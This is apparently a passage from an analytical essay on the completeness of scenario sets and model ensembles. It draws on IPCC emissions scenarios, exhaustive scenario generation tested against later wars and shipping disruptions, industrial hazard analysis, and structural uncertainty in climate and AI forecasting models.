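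A change that keeps its direction in 20 versions is better supported than one that appears in a single version, but the 20 versions are far from independent tests. All four lists come from the same 15 variables, many of which are correlated. Coal use has a correlation of 0.80 with carbon dioxide emissions and 0.78 with methane, so even the energy-only and emissions-only lists partly measure the same thing.

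One check did look outside the 15 variables. The database also records what category of policy each scenario assumes, and the researchers calculated how concentrated the scenarios were by category before and after weighting. The weights corrected for duplication on the chosen variables, but almost every version made the scenarios more concentrated by policy category, which the weights ignored. The researchers could detect this only because the database included that category.

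Beath and colleagues say that reweighting does not identify gaps in the range of solutions that scenarios explore. The sum in D runs over the scenarios in the collection, so a future that nobody submitted has no weight to raise. They also warn of a new kind of overconfidence. Unusual scenarios get more weight, which could reward teams for producing extreme ones, and a user who can choose the weights can favor a preferred story.

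### Storylines built on two axes

The same question applies to small sets of storylines. In 2024, Carlsen and colleagues compared six global environmental scenario sets and judged the sets' diversity to be relatively good. In 2016, Carlsen and colleagues had found that the storylines behind the IPCC's older emissions scenarios were not maximally diverse. These findings are compatible because a set can be well spread without being the best-spread set its variables allow. Judgments about the diversity of those older scenarios can also depend heavily on the variables used.

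The IPCC published those scenarios in 2000, in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling teams produced the 40 scenarios from four storylines. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) describes how a group of experts created the storylines. The experts chose two key uncertainties and gave each two opposite outcomes. The world would either globalise or split into regions, and it would pursue either conventional or sustainable development. Each of the four combinations became a storyline.

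The four storylines fill all four cells, so coverage is complete by that count. The group then filled in population, economic growth, energy intensity, carbon intensity, the availability of fossil fuels and land use to suit each combination. In the regional, conventional world, for example, people keep burning cheap fossil fuels, the economy grows slowly and the population grows fast. If each of these six features had only two states and counted as a variable alongside the original two, there would be 2⁸ = 256 cells, and the same four storylines would fill 1.6% of them.

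Any set of four scenarios would score 1.6% on that grid, so the fall from 100% is not a mark against this particular set. It is more useful to know which empty cells hold plausible futures. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) uses cross-impact balance analysis to look for them.

In this method, experts score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another. For any combination of states, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the scenario. The combination is consistent if no variable has a state with a higher total than the one chosen. Suppose experts say that fast AI progress promotes concentrated control with a score of 2, unreliable systems promote dispersed control with a score of 1, and nothing else affects control. If progress is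 fast and systems are unreliable, concentrated control gets 2 and dispersed control gets 1, so a scenario with dispersed control is inconsistent. A computer can run this check on every combination, including those nobody has written a story about.

Schweizer and Kriegler found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency, and that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. Schweizer had reached a similar result in her doctoral research, summarised in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed those in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the experts' scores. The low-emission scenarios were more sensitive, and became much more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy. She recommended making energy and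 emissions policy explicit variables.

The search does more than a coverage score can, because it identifies a particular type of future and gives a reason to take it seriously. That reason is only as good as the experts' scores, and a consistent future may still be unlikely. The search is also limited to combinations of the listed states. It found the carbon-intensive futures because the list already had the states needed to describe them.

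Schweizer's second case shows how adding drivers can widen the range of outcomes. She set bounds on American electricity demand in 2050 by listing developments that could push it very high or very low. Long-range plug-in hybrid cars alone added about 40% to a simple projection of past trends, extra air conditioning about 10% and heat pumps about 8%. In the low case, efficiency measures avoided 40% of expected demand. Her range was much wider than the one in the official outlooks of 2008 and 2009, neither of which accounted for significant technological change by 2030. Part of the difference may come from her longer horizon, but the official range also left out technologies that people already knew how to build.

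### Economies that stop growing

The Sixth Assessment database has a gap in its coverage of degrowth and post-growth futures, which critics had pointed out before the report appeared. In a degrowth scenario, economic output declines because of stringent climate policy. "Post-growth" is a broader term for futures that do not rely on growth. In *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (2021), Keyßer and Lenzen wrote that the IPCC and the modellers who supply most of its scenarios had neglected degrowth. As a first step towards filling the gap, they compared their own degrowth scenarios with the IPCC's standard types.

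The omission goes back to the storylines, since most scenarios in the database build on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the successors to the four storylines of 2000. *Post-growth and the lack of diversity in the scenario framework* points out that all of these pathways assume the world economy will grow until 2100. It argues that this assumption is a value judgement that restricts the options decision-makers see, and so conflicts with the IPCC's mandate to be neutral about policy. *Modelling beyond growth perspectives for sustainable climate futures* adds that in these pathways an absence of growth signals bad outcomes for sustainability. A reader looking for a low-growth future will therefore find it combined with other problems.

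The missing future was a known possibility. CLICCS, a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, notes in *The Implications of Degrowth Scenarios for the Plausibility of Climate Futures* that the IPCC's 2022 reports on adaptation and mitigation both discussed degrowth. The missing future also differs from the others in gross domestic product, which the database records. GDP is one of the 15 variables in the weighting study, and no other variable has a larger share under either the expert or the adjusted weights. Yet the weights did not reveal the gap. A coverage count would have revealed it if the analyst had listed "shrinking" as a state of the economy, but could have come out as complete if the list had only "fast growth" and "slow growth".

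The list of variables may also have helped to keep these futures out. According to Beath and colleagues, the 15 variables were part of the minimum data a scenario had to report to be considered for the database. One participant in the IPCC's selection of scenarios told the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, that they had asked two research teams to submit their degrowth work, but neither could because putting the data into the required format was a lot of work. The participant doubts that their submissions would have changed the final selection, because most of the 60 or so people involved came from the community whose models assume growth. This account comes from one person, who wanted the scenarios included.

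Modellers can reply, with some justification, that a database can only collect what researchers have produced. *A broader landscape of post-growth pathways*, a 2026 review, finds that most post-growth scenarios have appeared in the past five years, so few existed when the IPCC was collecting. Some climate modellers have accepted part of the criticism. Dekker and colleagues (2023), in *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled*, measured how much of the variation in the database comes from the choice of model, the climate outcome and other assumptions, and found that the other assumptions explained little.

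Dekker and colleagues take the small effect of these assumptions as a reason to doubt that the database represents a wide range of futures, rather than as evidence that the assumptions hardly matter. Most scenarios in the database share the same "middle of the road" pathway and minimize the cost of meeting a climate target, and an assumption that hardly varies cannot explain much variation. Dekker and colleagues call for a systematic effort to vary the assumptions, and name post-growth as one option.

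If modellers add scenarios with shrinking economies, the 15 variables will reflect the change, and the first such scenarios will probably get high weights because they lie far from the rest. But the 2026 review counts a reduction in output as only one of seven elements of post-growth, alongside others such as equity and the reorganisation of the economy. It finds that even the new scenarios do little to represent households, gender inequality, or inequality between rich and poor regions. The formula would treat two post-growth futures as duplicates if they had identical curves for output, energy and emissions, even if the poorest households bore most of the cuts in only one of them.

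## How have exhaustive scenario sets fared against later events?

Later events sometimes reveal a future that nobody submitted to a scenario database, which reweighting the database cannot do. A *retrospective check* compares a scenario set built as of a past date with what happened afterwards. It is most useful for a set presented as exhaustive, because leaving out an event such as a war then means there is a fault in the model or the search behind the set. A workshop group that wrote only four stories may simply have had no room for the war.

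### Everything that five events can reach

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that builds exhaustive scenario sets. The analyst gives it a starting situation and a list of possible events, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A story is a sequence of events in which each event's conditions are met when it occurs. The analyst chooses the variables and the maximum number of events in a story. The program finds every combination of the variables' final states that a story can reach within that limit, and returns one story for each combination.

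The stories also have to make sense. Actors may only do things that serve their aims, respond to something done to them, or lead to an action of either kind. Every event must connect to the rest of the story. By the end, something the organisation cares about must have changed, and the outcome must differ from the one it already expects. The program does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

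Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the search with a simplified version of an exercise that the oil company Shell ran in 1972. The scenarios fall into four cells, depending on whether the oil producers' cartel stays coordinated and whether its region is at war. Shell expected a united cartel and peace, so the program skips that cell. With three events, it reaches two others. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. The last cell, a divided cartel and a war, takes four events, so the three-event set leaves it out. "Exhaustive" here means that the set includes every unexpected outcome that can be reached within the chosen number of events.

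### Wars between six countries

The first case study covers possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each of the 15 pairs of countries is a variable with two states, at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cells. The 65 types of event come from a taxonomy for coding news reports and range from public statements to attacks.

A script set the starting position for 1 January 2021 from the previous week's news and from tables of borders, alliances, sanctions and similar facts. No pair of countries was at war. Iran was hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States. Russia had tense relations with the same three countries, and China had tense relations with the United States. The other eight pairs were neutral. A hostile pair needs a mobilisation and a strike to go to war, and any other pair needs a threat first.

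With a limit of five events, the program reached eight outcomes. Five of them involve a single war: Iran and Israel, Iran and Ukraine, Iran and the United States, Russia and Ukraine, or Russia and the United States. The other three each combine two of these wars.

By 1 January 2026, three of the five pairs had fought. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in April and October 2024 and again in June 2025, when the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. None of the ten pairs that stay at peace in every scenario went to war.

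Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, so the result is much better than chance. But it is mostly due to the starting position, because all three wars were between pairs that were already tense or hostile on 1 January 2021. An analyst who listed the seven such pairs and ran no program would also have caught every war, with four false alarms instead of two.

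The result is weaker if one compares whole outcomes instead of single pairs. Each outcome gives the state of all 15 pairs, so the outcome "Iran and Israel at war" also has Russia and Ukraine at peace. The table shows which combinations occurred.

| Dates | Pairs at war | One of the eight outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Until 23 February 2022 | None | No, excluded as the expected outcome |
| From 24 February 2022, except the dates below | Russia–Ukraine | Yes |
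| Exchanges in April and October 2024; 13–21 June 2025 | Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel | No |
| 22–24 June 2025 | Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, Iran–United States | No |

By this count, seven of the eight outcomes never occurred. Raising the limit to seven events adds three outcomes, one of which combines the war in Ukraine with a war between Iran and the United States. None of the 11 outcomes includes three wars at once. A company that trades separately with each country may not care about the combinations, but a government that supplies weapons to both Ukraine and Israel has to consider them.

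### Four shipping routes

The second case study examines how a disrupted sea route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. In the Suez Canal example, a manufacturer in Europe gets its parts from Asia. Three yes-or-no variables give eight cells: whether the canal is closed, whether container lines have diverted their ships, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. The model's 17 types of event come from earlier research on supply-chain risk.

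With five events, the program reached three outcomes: the Suez Canal closed, the lines diverted, or both. Production continues in all three. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal for a week and some ships went round Africa, which matches "both". Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count this match, because they had used the incident to set their threshold for a closed canal. They do count the container lines' diversion away from the Red Sea, which began in mid-December 2023 after attacks on ships.

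The set does not include the plant stoppages that followed. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted plants in Europe because the diversions had delayed parts and materials. In the model, a manufacturer stops a line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is six events before the stop itself, and the limit was five. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that a larger limit could produce a stoppage. But their runs with up to seven events still produce only three outcomes, so a stoppage needs at least eight events, if the model can produce one at all.

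The limit applies to the number of events, regardless of how long they take or how likely they are. Each late delivery counts as one event, whether the parts arrive a day or a month late. A war between Iran and the United States takes two events, so by this measure it is closer to the present situation than a factory running out of parts.

A drought reduced traffic on the Panama Canal from mid-2023, and from January 2024 the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail. The Panama set includes the right outcome, in which shipping lines have diverted and the canal is open. But in the story for that outcome, something blocks the canal, ships sail through the Strait of Magellan instead, and the authorities later clear the blockage. The model includes drought, but the program returns only one story per outcome, and here it returned a blockage story. The model has no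 rail transport, so no story could have included Maersk's response.

The Baltimore set came closer to later events. A ship hit the city's Key Bridge in March 2024, which closed the port and sent container lines elsewhere. In one scenario the port closes and then the lines divert, along with a surge in demand, an inflated order and a surcharge that no source records. None of the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz occurred.

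### Why the sets missed what they missed

A model can only produce events that someone has put into it. Rail transport across Panama was missing from the list of events, and raising the limit would not have added it. Similarly, the conflict model's only actors are six countries, so it leaves out Yemen's Houthi movement, which carried out the attacks in the Red Sea. This resembles the missing states and omitted variables discussed earlier, except that the gap is in the events.

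The factory stoppages had their own variable, and the three simultaneous wars of June 2025 had a cell. The search stopped too early to reach these outcomes, and more computing time might have been enough. But a user in 2021 could not have known this from the set, because it omits both outcomes that are impossible in the model and outcomes that merely take too many events. For example, the ten peaceful pairs in the five-event set don't show that wars involving China can't happen, since Abdelwahed and colleagues say that a larger limit would allow them.

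The Red Sea diversion matched its scenario only on the coded variables. In the scenario's story, the canal is blocked and the authorities clear it. A company that planned for this would have prepared for an accident, but the real cause was a series of attacks, and the diversion lasted more than two years. The scenario in which only Iran and the United States are at war differs from events in a similar way, because in its story Iran strikes first. A check that compares only the coded outcomes counts both scenarios as successes. Cells that are too broad can therefore inflate the results of a retrospective check, just as they inflate a coverage score.

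### Could the successes be due to hindsight?

Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison with later events as an illustration, "rather than as a standalone test". They are right to be cautious, because they wrote the model in 2026, when they already knew what had happened.

They took several precautions. Their script reads only sources dated before 1 January 2021, and they set the thresholds for the conflict case using news from 2020. The shipping events come from publications that were available at the time. They also included the Strait of Hormuz, where nothing in the set came true, which suggests that they did not pick only successes.

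These precautions do not cover the choice of what to model, and Abdelwahed and colleagues do not explain why they chose these countries and routes. Five of the six countries fought in at least one of the three wars. The six do not include Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war in October 2020, although Abdelwahed and colleagues used that war to set a threshold. An analyst working that December might well have included them. In 2021 there was also little apparent reason to study the port of Baltimore alongside Suez, Panama and Hormuz, but by 2026 the bridge collapse had made it an obvious choice.

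Hindsight could also have influenced the model's rules and tables. One table lists "revisionist" states, which want to change the existing order. Anyone who fills it in for 2021 has to ignore what Russia did in 2022, which is difficult even for a careful researcher.

The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because hindsight cannot explain them. Abdelwahed and colleagues knew about the stoppages of January 2024 and made stopped production one of their three variables, yet the program's scenarios did not include them. To test the successes properly, someone could run the unchanged model from a date in late 2026, publish the scenarios and compare them with events in 2031.

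### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers have worked on this problem for much longer. In the nuclear industry, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimates how often each would occur and adds up the results. In draft guidance on these assessments, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns values such as how often a pump fails, model uncertainty concerns choices such as how best to represent operators' behaviour in an emergency, and *completeness uncertainty* concerns what the assessment leaves out.

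The NRC's draft guidance attributes completeness uncertainty to phenomena that nobody has recognised and to factors that people have identified but have no agreed method for including. The degrowth futures missing from the IPCC's database were closer to the second kind. The NRC published the first edition of the guidance in 2009, and the current one is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

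Analysts need to treat completeness uncertainty separately because the usual error range does not include it. Suppose the listed chains add up to one accident in 100,000 years, and uncertainty about the failure rates gives a range from a third of that rate to three times it. If the analysts have missed a chain that would cause an accident once in 10,000 years, the true rate is 11 times their estimate and far outside the range. More precise data on pumps would narrow the range but would not account for the missing chain. If the estimates for the listed chains are right, omissions can only make the total too low.

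Chemical and oil companies often look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant's design part by part and asks what could cause each possible deviation, such as too much pressure or too little flow, and what would follow. A team that has considered every deviation for every part, as if filling in a grid, may feel that it has covered everything. But neither HAZOP nor a similar method based on how components fail guarantees completeness, according to *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017). Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, trace the problem to the method's reliance on experience. Experts who define hazards from past accidents and their own judgement may have difficulty identifying one that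 nobody has met before.

### Counting the hazards that the drawings did not show

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and "which remain uninvestigated". Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, published figures for a real plant, a new unit at the Danish company Grindsted Products that they followed from its design to its first runs. The unit separated methanol, which is poisonous and highly flammable, from another product.

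Taylor and colleagues defined completeness both as the share of risk sources that an analysis finds and as the share of the expected loss that those sources account for. The first measure resembles a count of cells, and the second resembles coverage in the statistical sense. They acknowledged that calculating either share directly is circular, because it requires already knowing all the risks, so they compared several methods with one another and with experience of running the plant.

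The team applied four methods in turn:

- **HAZOP.** The team examined nine parts of the plant for deviations.
- **Action error analysis.** For each of 15 steps in the operating procedure, the team considered ten possible errors, such as acting too early, too late or on the wrong object.
- **Hazard tree.** The team used a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports.
- **Safety officer's checks.** Two people spent two days inspecting the plant before start-up.

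The first two methods together found 99% of the roughly 200 hazards identifiable from the drawings. The hazard tree took 20 minutes and raised the share to 99.5%, and the safety officer's checks brought it to 100%. During commissioning, when the company tested and started the plant, the team found about 20 more hazards that could not have been identified from the drawings. The analysis had therefore found only about 90% of all the hazards known by then.

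Some problems found at that stage involved details that designers rarely draw. Drain taps on the heating jacket pointed at another pipe, so hot water would have splashed the operator. One valve was the wrong way round, but several engineers had examined it without noticing because it looked correct. The team also found that its HAZOP forms had omitted a variable, the height of components, so it had overlooked that methanol could flow back down a vertical pipe and escape through a pump.

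Each method was complete only for the kinds of problem it was designed to find. The HAZOP could in principle cover every disturbance, but the team carried it out without the operating procedures, which were not available at the time, so it missed hazards such as a valve that an operator forgets to close after the previous step. The action error analysis fully listed the errors for each normal step, but did not cover how operators recover when something has gone wrong.

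The number of disturbances the team found also depended on its prompts. It had earlier analysed a version of the plant that the company never built, and for the second analysis it added a printed list of possible causes. In the parts the two designs shared, it recorded 19 disturbances, up from 9. Taylor and colleagues attribute the increase to the list, though the team had also gained experience between the two analyses.

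The team had noticed one of the most serious problems during the design work. A single fault in the control system could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and might release boiling methanol. The team made some changes at that stage, but the written instruction was ambiguous and nobody finished the fix. The team rediscovered the problem in the last days of testing.

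The 90% is a rough estimate from one plant, and Taylor and colleagues calculated it assuming that no hazards remained. They reported immediately after commissioning and said that only several years of operation would show how safe the plant was. If operators later found 30 more hazards that the drawings could not show, the share would fall to 80%. The count may also include minor problems, since one of the 20 faults listed from testing and commissioning is that sunlight made a display unreadable.

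A distillation unit is an easier subject than the future of AI because it has a fixed boundary, it obeys well-understood physics, and its builders can test it before they use it. The 90% figure therefore can't be carried over to a set of AI scenarios. The figure is also a share of the number of hazards. Taylor and colleagues did not report the share of expected loss, for which the valve under the boiling methanol would have counted far more than the display.

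## Can running a model many times reveal what the model leaves out?

The Danish team could find only the hazards that its members and their checklists led them to ask about. An analyst can run a computer simulation thousands of times with different inputs, and the runs can produce combinations that nobody has thought of. Climate scientists call such a collection of runs an *ensemble*. A large ensemble can reveal a missing future if that future depends on the model's inputs, but more runs will not produce a future that the model's equations rule out.

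### Inputs and equations

A simulation takes a list of inputs, θ, and calculates an outcome, m(θ). *Input uncertainty*, which nuclear engineers call parameter uncertainty, is uncertainty about which numbers to put into θ. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which quantities the model m should contain and how they affect one another. An analyst who tries every permitted θ gets every outcome that m can produce. More runs cannot produce an outcome outside that set, because the model's structure excludes it.

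Suppose a forecaster measures AI progress by the length of the longest task that AI systems can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The length is eight hours today, and the forecaster's model assumes it doubles every four months. The forecaster is unsure of the doubling time, so they run the model with values from three to six months. Growth is exponential in every run, and the length is finite on every date.

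A second forecaster starts from the same figures but assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 40 months, so the task length becomes infinite after 40 months. If the first doubling takes between three and six months, that date falls between 30 and 60 months from now, whatever the starting length.

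The first model never produces an infinite length, whereas the second always does within five years. Neither forecaster would learn this by varying the inputs. They could combine the models by adding an input for how much less time each doubling takes than the one before, with 0% and 10% as two of its values. But they would only know to add that input because somebody had already noticed the structural difference. The combined model would still leave out the possibility that a war or a ban stops progress.

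According to Elder and colleagues, energy modellers who explore uncertainty at all usually vary only their input data, and methods for varying a model's structure are less developed.

### A lower bound from climate science

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, made a similar distinction for the large models that simulate the atmosphere and oceans. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about which parameter values to use and which of the available ways to approximate a process such as cloud formation. Modellers can explore it by trying the alternatives. *Model inadequacy* means that no combination of those choices would reproduce every relevant aspect of the climate. They compare it to the situation of someone who has always lived in Spain and then visits South Africa. The visitor may expect different speed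 limits but will still expect cars to drive on the right, which could be fatal because South Africans drive on the left.

In one example, Stainforth and colleagues used 408 versions of a climate model, with different parameter values, to calculate how winter rainfall around the Mediterranean would change if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The results ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. They call such a range a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". A planner who trusts this kind of model has to allow for changes at least that large in both directions, but the results don't show how much larger the changes could be. Stainforth and colleagues expected the range to grow with further experiments, because nobody had yet explored the parameters and starting conditions thoroughly.

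They also knew of processes that the models of the time left out, including the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. They saw no sign that these processes would reduce climate change much, and they saw a growning number of ways the processes could make it worse. Running a model more times does not average out an omission that pushes every run in the same direction.

The lower bound depends on the extreme runs being credible. One version of the model might produce its 28% fall through a mechanism that could not operate in the real atmosphere. Stainforth and colleagues accept this, and would drop a run if its result came mainly from a process the model's design prevents it from capturing. They might also drop models that are substantially worse than the best available, but they are unwilling to go much further. Stainforth writes in slides on these ensembles that "To the extent that any simulations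 are a plausible future, they all are".

Stainforth and colleagues think the most common result in an ensemble should not be treated as the most probable one, because many parameter changes hardly affect the outcome and so the versions cluster near the original model's result. They also think it is pointless to weight versions by how well they match the recent climate, since all of them are far from matching it. Such weighting favours a model that misses the observations by five standard errors over one that misses by seven, when neither is realistic. Weighting also cannot add a missing process, just as reweighting the emissions database could not add a future that nobody had submitted.

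### Errors in the equations

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, extend the warning to economics, energy and several other fields. They define model-land as a hypothetical world in which researchers test simulations against other simulations and know every imperfection of their models. A "Big Surprise" is something that a model cannot mimic and that turns out to matter. They argue that a forecaster cannot simply update the model's probabilities after a Big Surprise, because those probabilities were conditional on the model and are now invalid.

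Thompson and Smith give a mathematical reason why structural error is harder to handle than input error. An analyst can spread probability over a range of numbers when an input is unknown, but an unknown structure is a function, and they see no clear way to spread a relevant probability over all the functions that a model might have been. The two forecasters above could give their equations 50% each, but that would leave no probability for the equations neither wrote down.

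Thompson and Smith argue that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, a slightly wrong model often gives answers that are far off. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow into a large error in the forecast, and forecasters deal with this by running the model from many starting points. In what Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect, the tiny error is in the equations. Many starting points do not help then, because every run uses the same wrong equations. A smooth model of economic growth may not be chaotic, so the Hawkmoth Effect is not a reason to dismiss it. But nobody can assign probabilities to equations that haven't been written down, and that problem affects the growth model just as much.

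How much forecasters can learn about structural error depends on how often they can repeat a forecast and check it against events. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if the same system makes hundreds of forecasts that people can compare with events. In a "climate-like" task, there may be only one forecast, or the world may have changed so much by the next one that forecasters need a different model. One of their examples is the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere. A forecast of what happens when AI systems can do most human work is also climate-like.

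Thompson and Smith accept that a model can expose its own gaps in one way. Some of their real-time forecasting systems have a "purple light", which warns users not to interpret the output as usual because the model has entered a region it has never explored or is producing abnormal results. The warning does not describe the missing event, and it can appear only once the model's state or output has become unusual.

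### What a run shows to be possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009) that people should read climate simulation results as claims about what is possibly true. On this reading, a run in which rainfall drops by 28% supports the claim that such a drop could happen, but a thousand runs without a 40% drop do not support the claim that a 40% drop is impossible.

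Betz compares two rules for deciding which futures belong in the range. Under *modal inductivism*, as Curry (2010) explains in a commentary on Betz's work, a statement about the future counts as possible only if someone can positively infer it from existing knowledge. Under *modal falsificationism*, a statement counts as possible until someone shows that it conflicts with existing knowledge. Betz thinks the IPCC's third report implicitly followed the inductive rule, which he considers severely flawed.

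How to interpret an empty part of an ensemble depends on which of these rules we follow. If no run of an economic model leads to lasting mass unemployment, an inductivist who relies on the model leaves that future out until someone derives it in another way. A falsificationist keeps it in until someone shows that it can't happen. The model's failure to produce it doesn't show that, because the model may not be able to represent it.

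In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, Betz grants that climate science cannot use falsificationism to find a robust upper limit for warming. He takes this as a reason for deeper cuts in emissions, not as an objection to falsificationism. That argument works less well for AI policy. More warming is a reason to cut emissions, but the AI futures that nobody has ruled out include some in which strict regulation does great harm and some in which lax regulation does. A range with no limits in either direction gives a ministry little help in choosing how strictly to regulate.

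Another weakness of the inductive rule is that models contain assumptions their makers know to be false, so a run does not by itself prove that its outcome is possible. Joel Katzav and other philosophers who prefer possibilities to probabilities have therefore had to explain when a result should be taken seriously. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* (2022) proposes asking whether each result is fully possible given what people know and, if so, how remote a possibility it is. Planners could not learn that remoteness from a bare list of possibilities.

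Betz also suggests a more modest use for simulations, writing in a conference paper that in some disciplines they may help more with creatively finding possibilities than with formally testing them. He had earlier proposed that the main function of climate simulations might be to foresee "future ozone-holes", a reference to the hole in the ozone layer that surprised scientists. A model can do this when known mechanisms interact in a way nobody expected, because its equations already imply the result.

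Dethier's *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* defends the use of probabilities. He argues that the case against them does not extend to every use of a climate model, and that a purely possibilist approach is less able to correct for biases in the models. He starts from the view that models provide evidence about probabilities in at least some cases. That seems right for quantities that forecasters have a long record of predicting or can check with simpler methods. Stainforth and colleagues themselves have more confidence in projections of average global temperature because simple energy-balance models agree with the complex ones. Dethier's defence is weaker for the effects of advanced AI, because nobody has a comparable record to use in correcting biases.

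### The chance that the model is wrong

A planner can put the doubt about a model into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote it for reports on catastrophic risks, such as the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

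Doubt about a model raises a very low probability estimate and, as Ord and colleagues point out, lowers a very high one. Coverage figures are usually high. Suppose a check finds that the real future has a 99% chance of falling inside the region an ensemble covers if the model is sound enough for this purpose, and the planner is 70% confident that it is. That case contributes 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693 to the overall probability of coverage. If the model is not sound enough, the chance of coverage is unknown, so that case contributes anywhere from 0 to 0.30. The overall probability is therefore between 69.3% and 99.3%.

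| Inside the region if the model is sound | Confidence in the model | Lowest true figure | Highest true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 70% | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 80% | 79.2% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 89.1% | 99.1% |

Running the model enough extra times to raise the first column from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the lowest figure, while raising confidence in the model by ten points adds 9.9. The highest figure applies if the region would contain the real future even when the model is wrong, which could happen if the region is very wide. If the region has an even chance of containing the real future when the model is wrong, the true figure is 84.3%.

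The 70% has to come from judgement. Ord and colleagues make that judgement easier to examine by splitting it into three probabilities: that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. If these are 90%, 80% and 97%, their product is about 70%.

Two historical cases show how a range of estimates can miss the truth. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older, and part of the problem was that nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth. A colleague might have caught the bomb designers' mistake, since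 they understood the physics they had left out, but nobody could have told Kelvin about radioactivity when he made his estimates.

### Do several models close the gap?

An obvious remedy is to use several models with different equations. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) describes ensembles in which many groups run their own climate models on the same experiments. The results sample the uncertainty in starting conditions, parameters and model design.

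If two models are each 70% likely to be sound and their flaws are independent, the probability that both are unsound is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the probability that at least one is sound is 91%. By the soundness formula, combining the regions they cover raises the minimum true coverage from 69.3% to 90.1%. A third such model would raise it to 96.3%.

Shared flaws remove most of this gain. Suppose half of each model's 30% chance of failure comes from a flaw they have in common, such as a process that every textbook omits, and the rest is independent. The lowest figure for two models is then about 82%. Adding more models of the same family can never raise it above 84%, because there is still a 15% chance that they are all wrong together.

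Climate models have much in common. Stainforth and colleagues note that modelling centres collaborate, read the same papers and learn from the same textbooks. The centres also faced the same limits on computing power, so none could simulate a century of global climate in enough detail to include individual clouds. Agreement between the models is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Disagreement is still useful because it shows where the choice of equations matters. Thompson and Smith add that it is unclear why a collection of imperfect models should represent a probability distribution.

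Different kinds of evidence are more likely to fail independently. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. The study first argued from theory that any black holes the machine created would quickly decay. In case that theory was wrong, it also calculated what long-lived black holes would do to dense stars. Cosmic rays would create such black holes in those stars too, so if the black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The same mistake is unlikely to undermine both the theory of black-hole decay and the argument from the surviving stars.

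Analysts can also vary the structure inside one model. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ross (2026) does this for cross-impact balance analysis, the method Schweizer and Kriegler used to find that the IPCC's older storylines included too few carbon-intensive futures. Ross treats the experts' scores as uncertain and draws a new table of scores for different runs. In the earlier AI example, a fast, dispersed, unreliable future was inconsistent because concentrated control scored 2 and dispersed control only 1. If the score for concentrated control were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3, that future would be consistent in a third of the draws.

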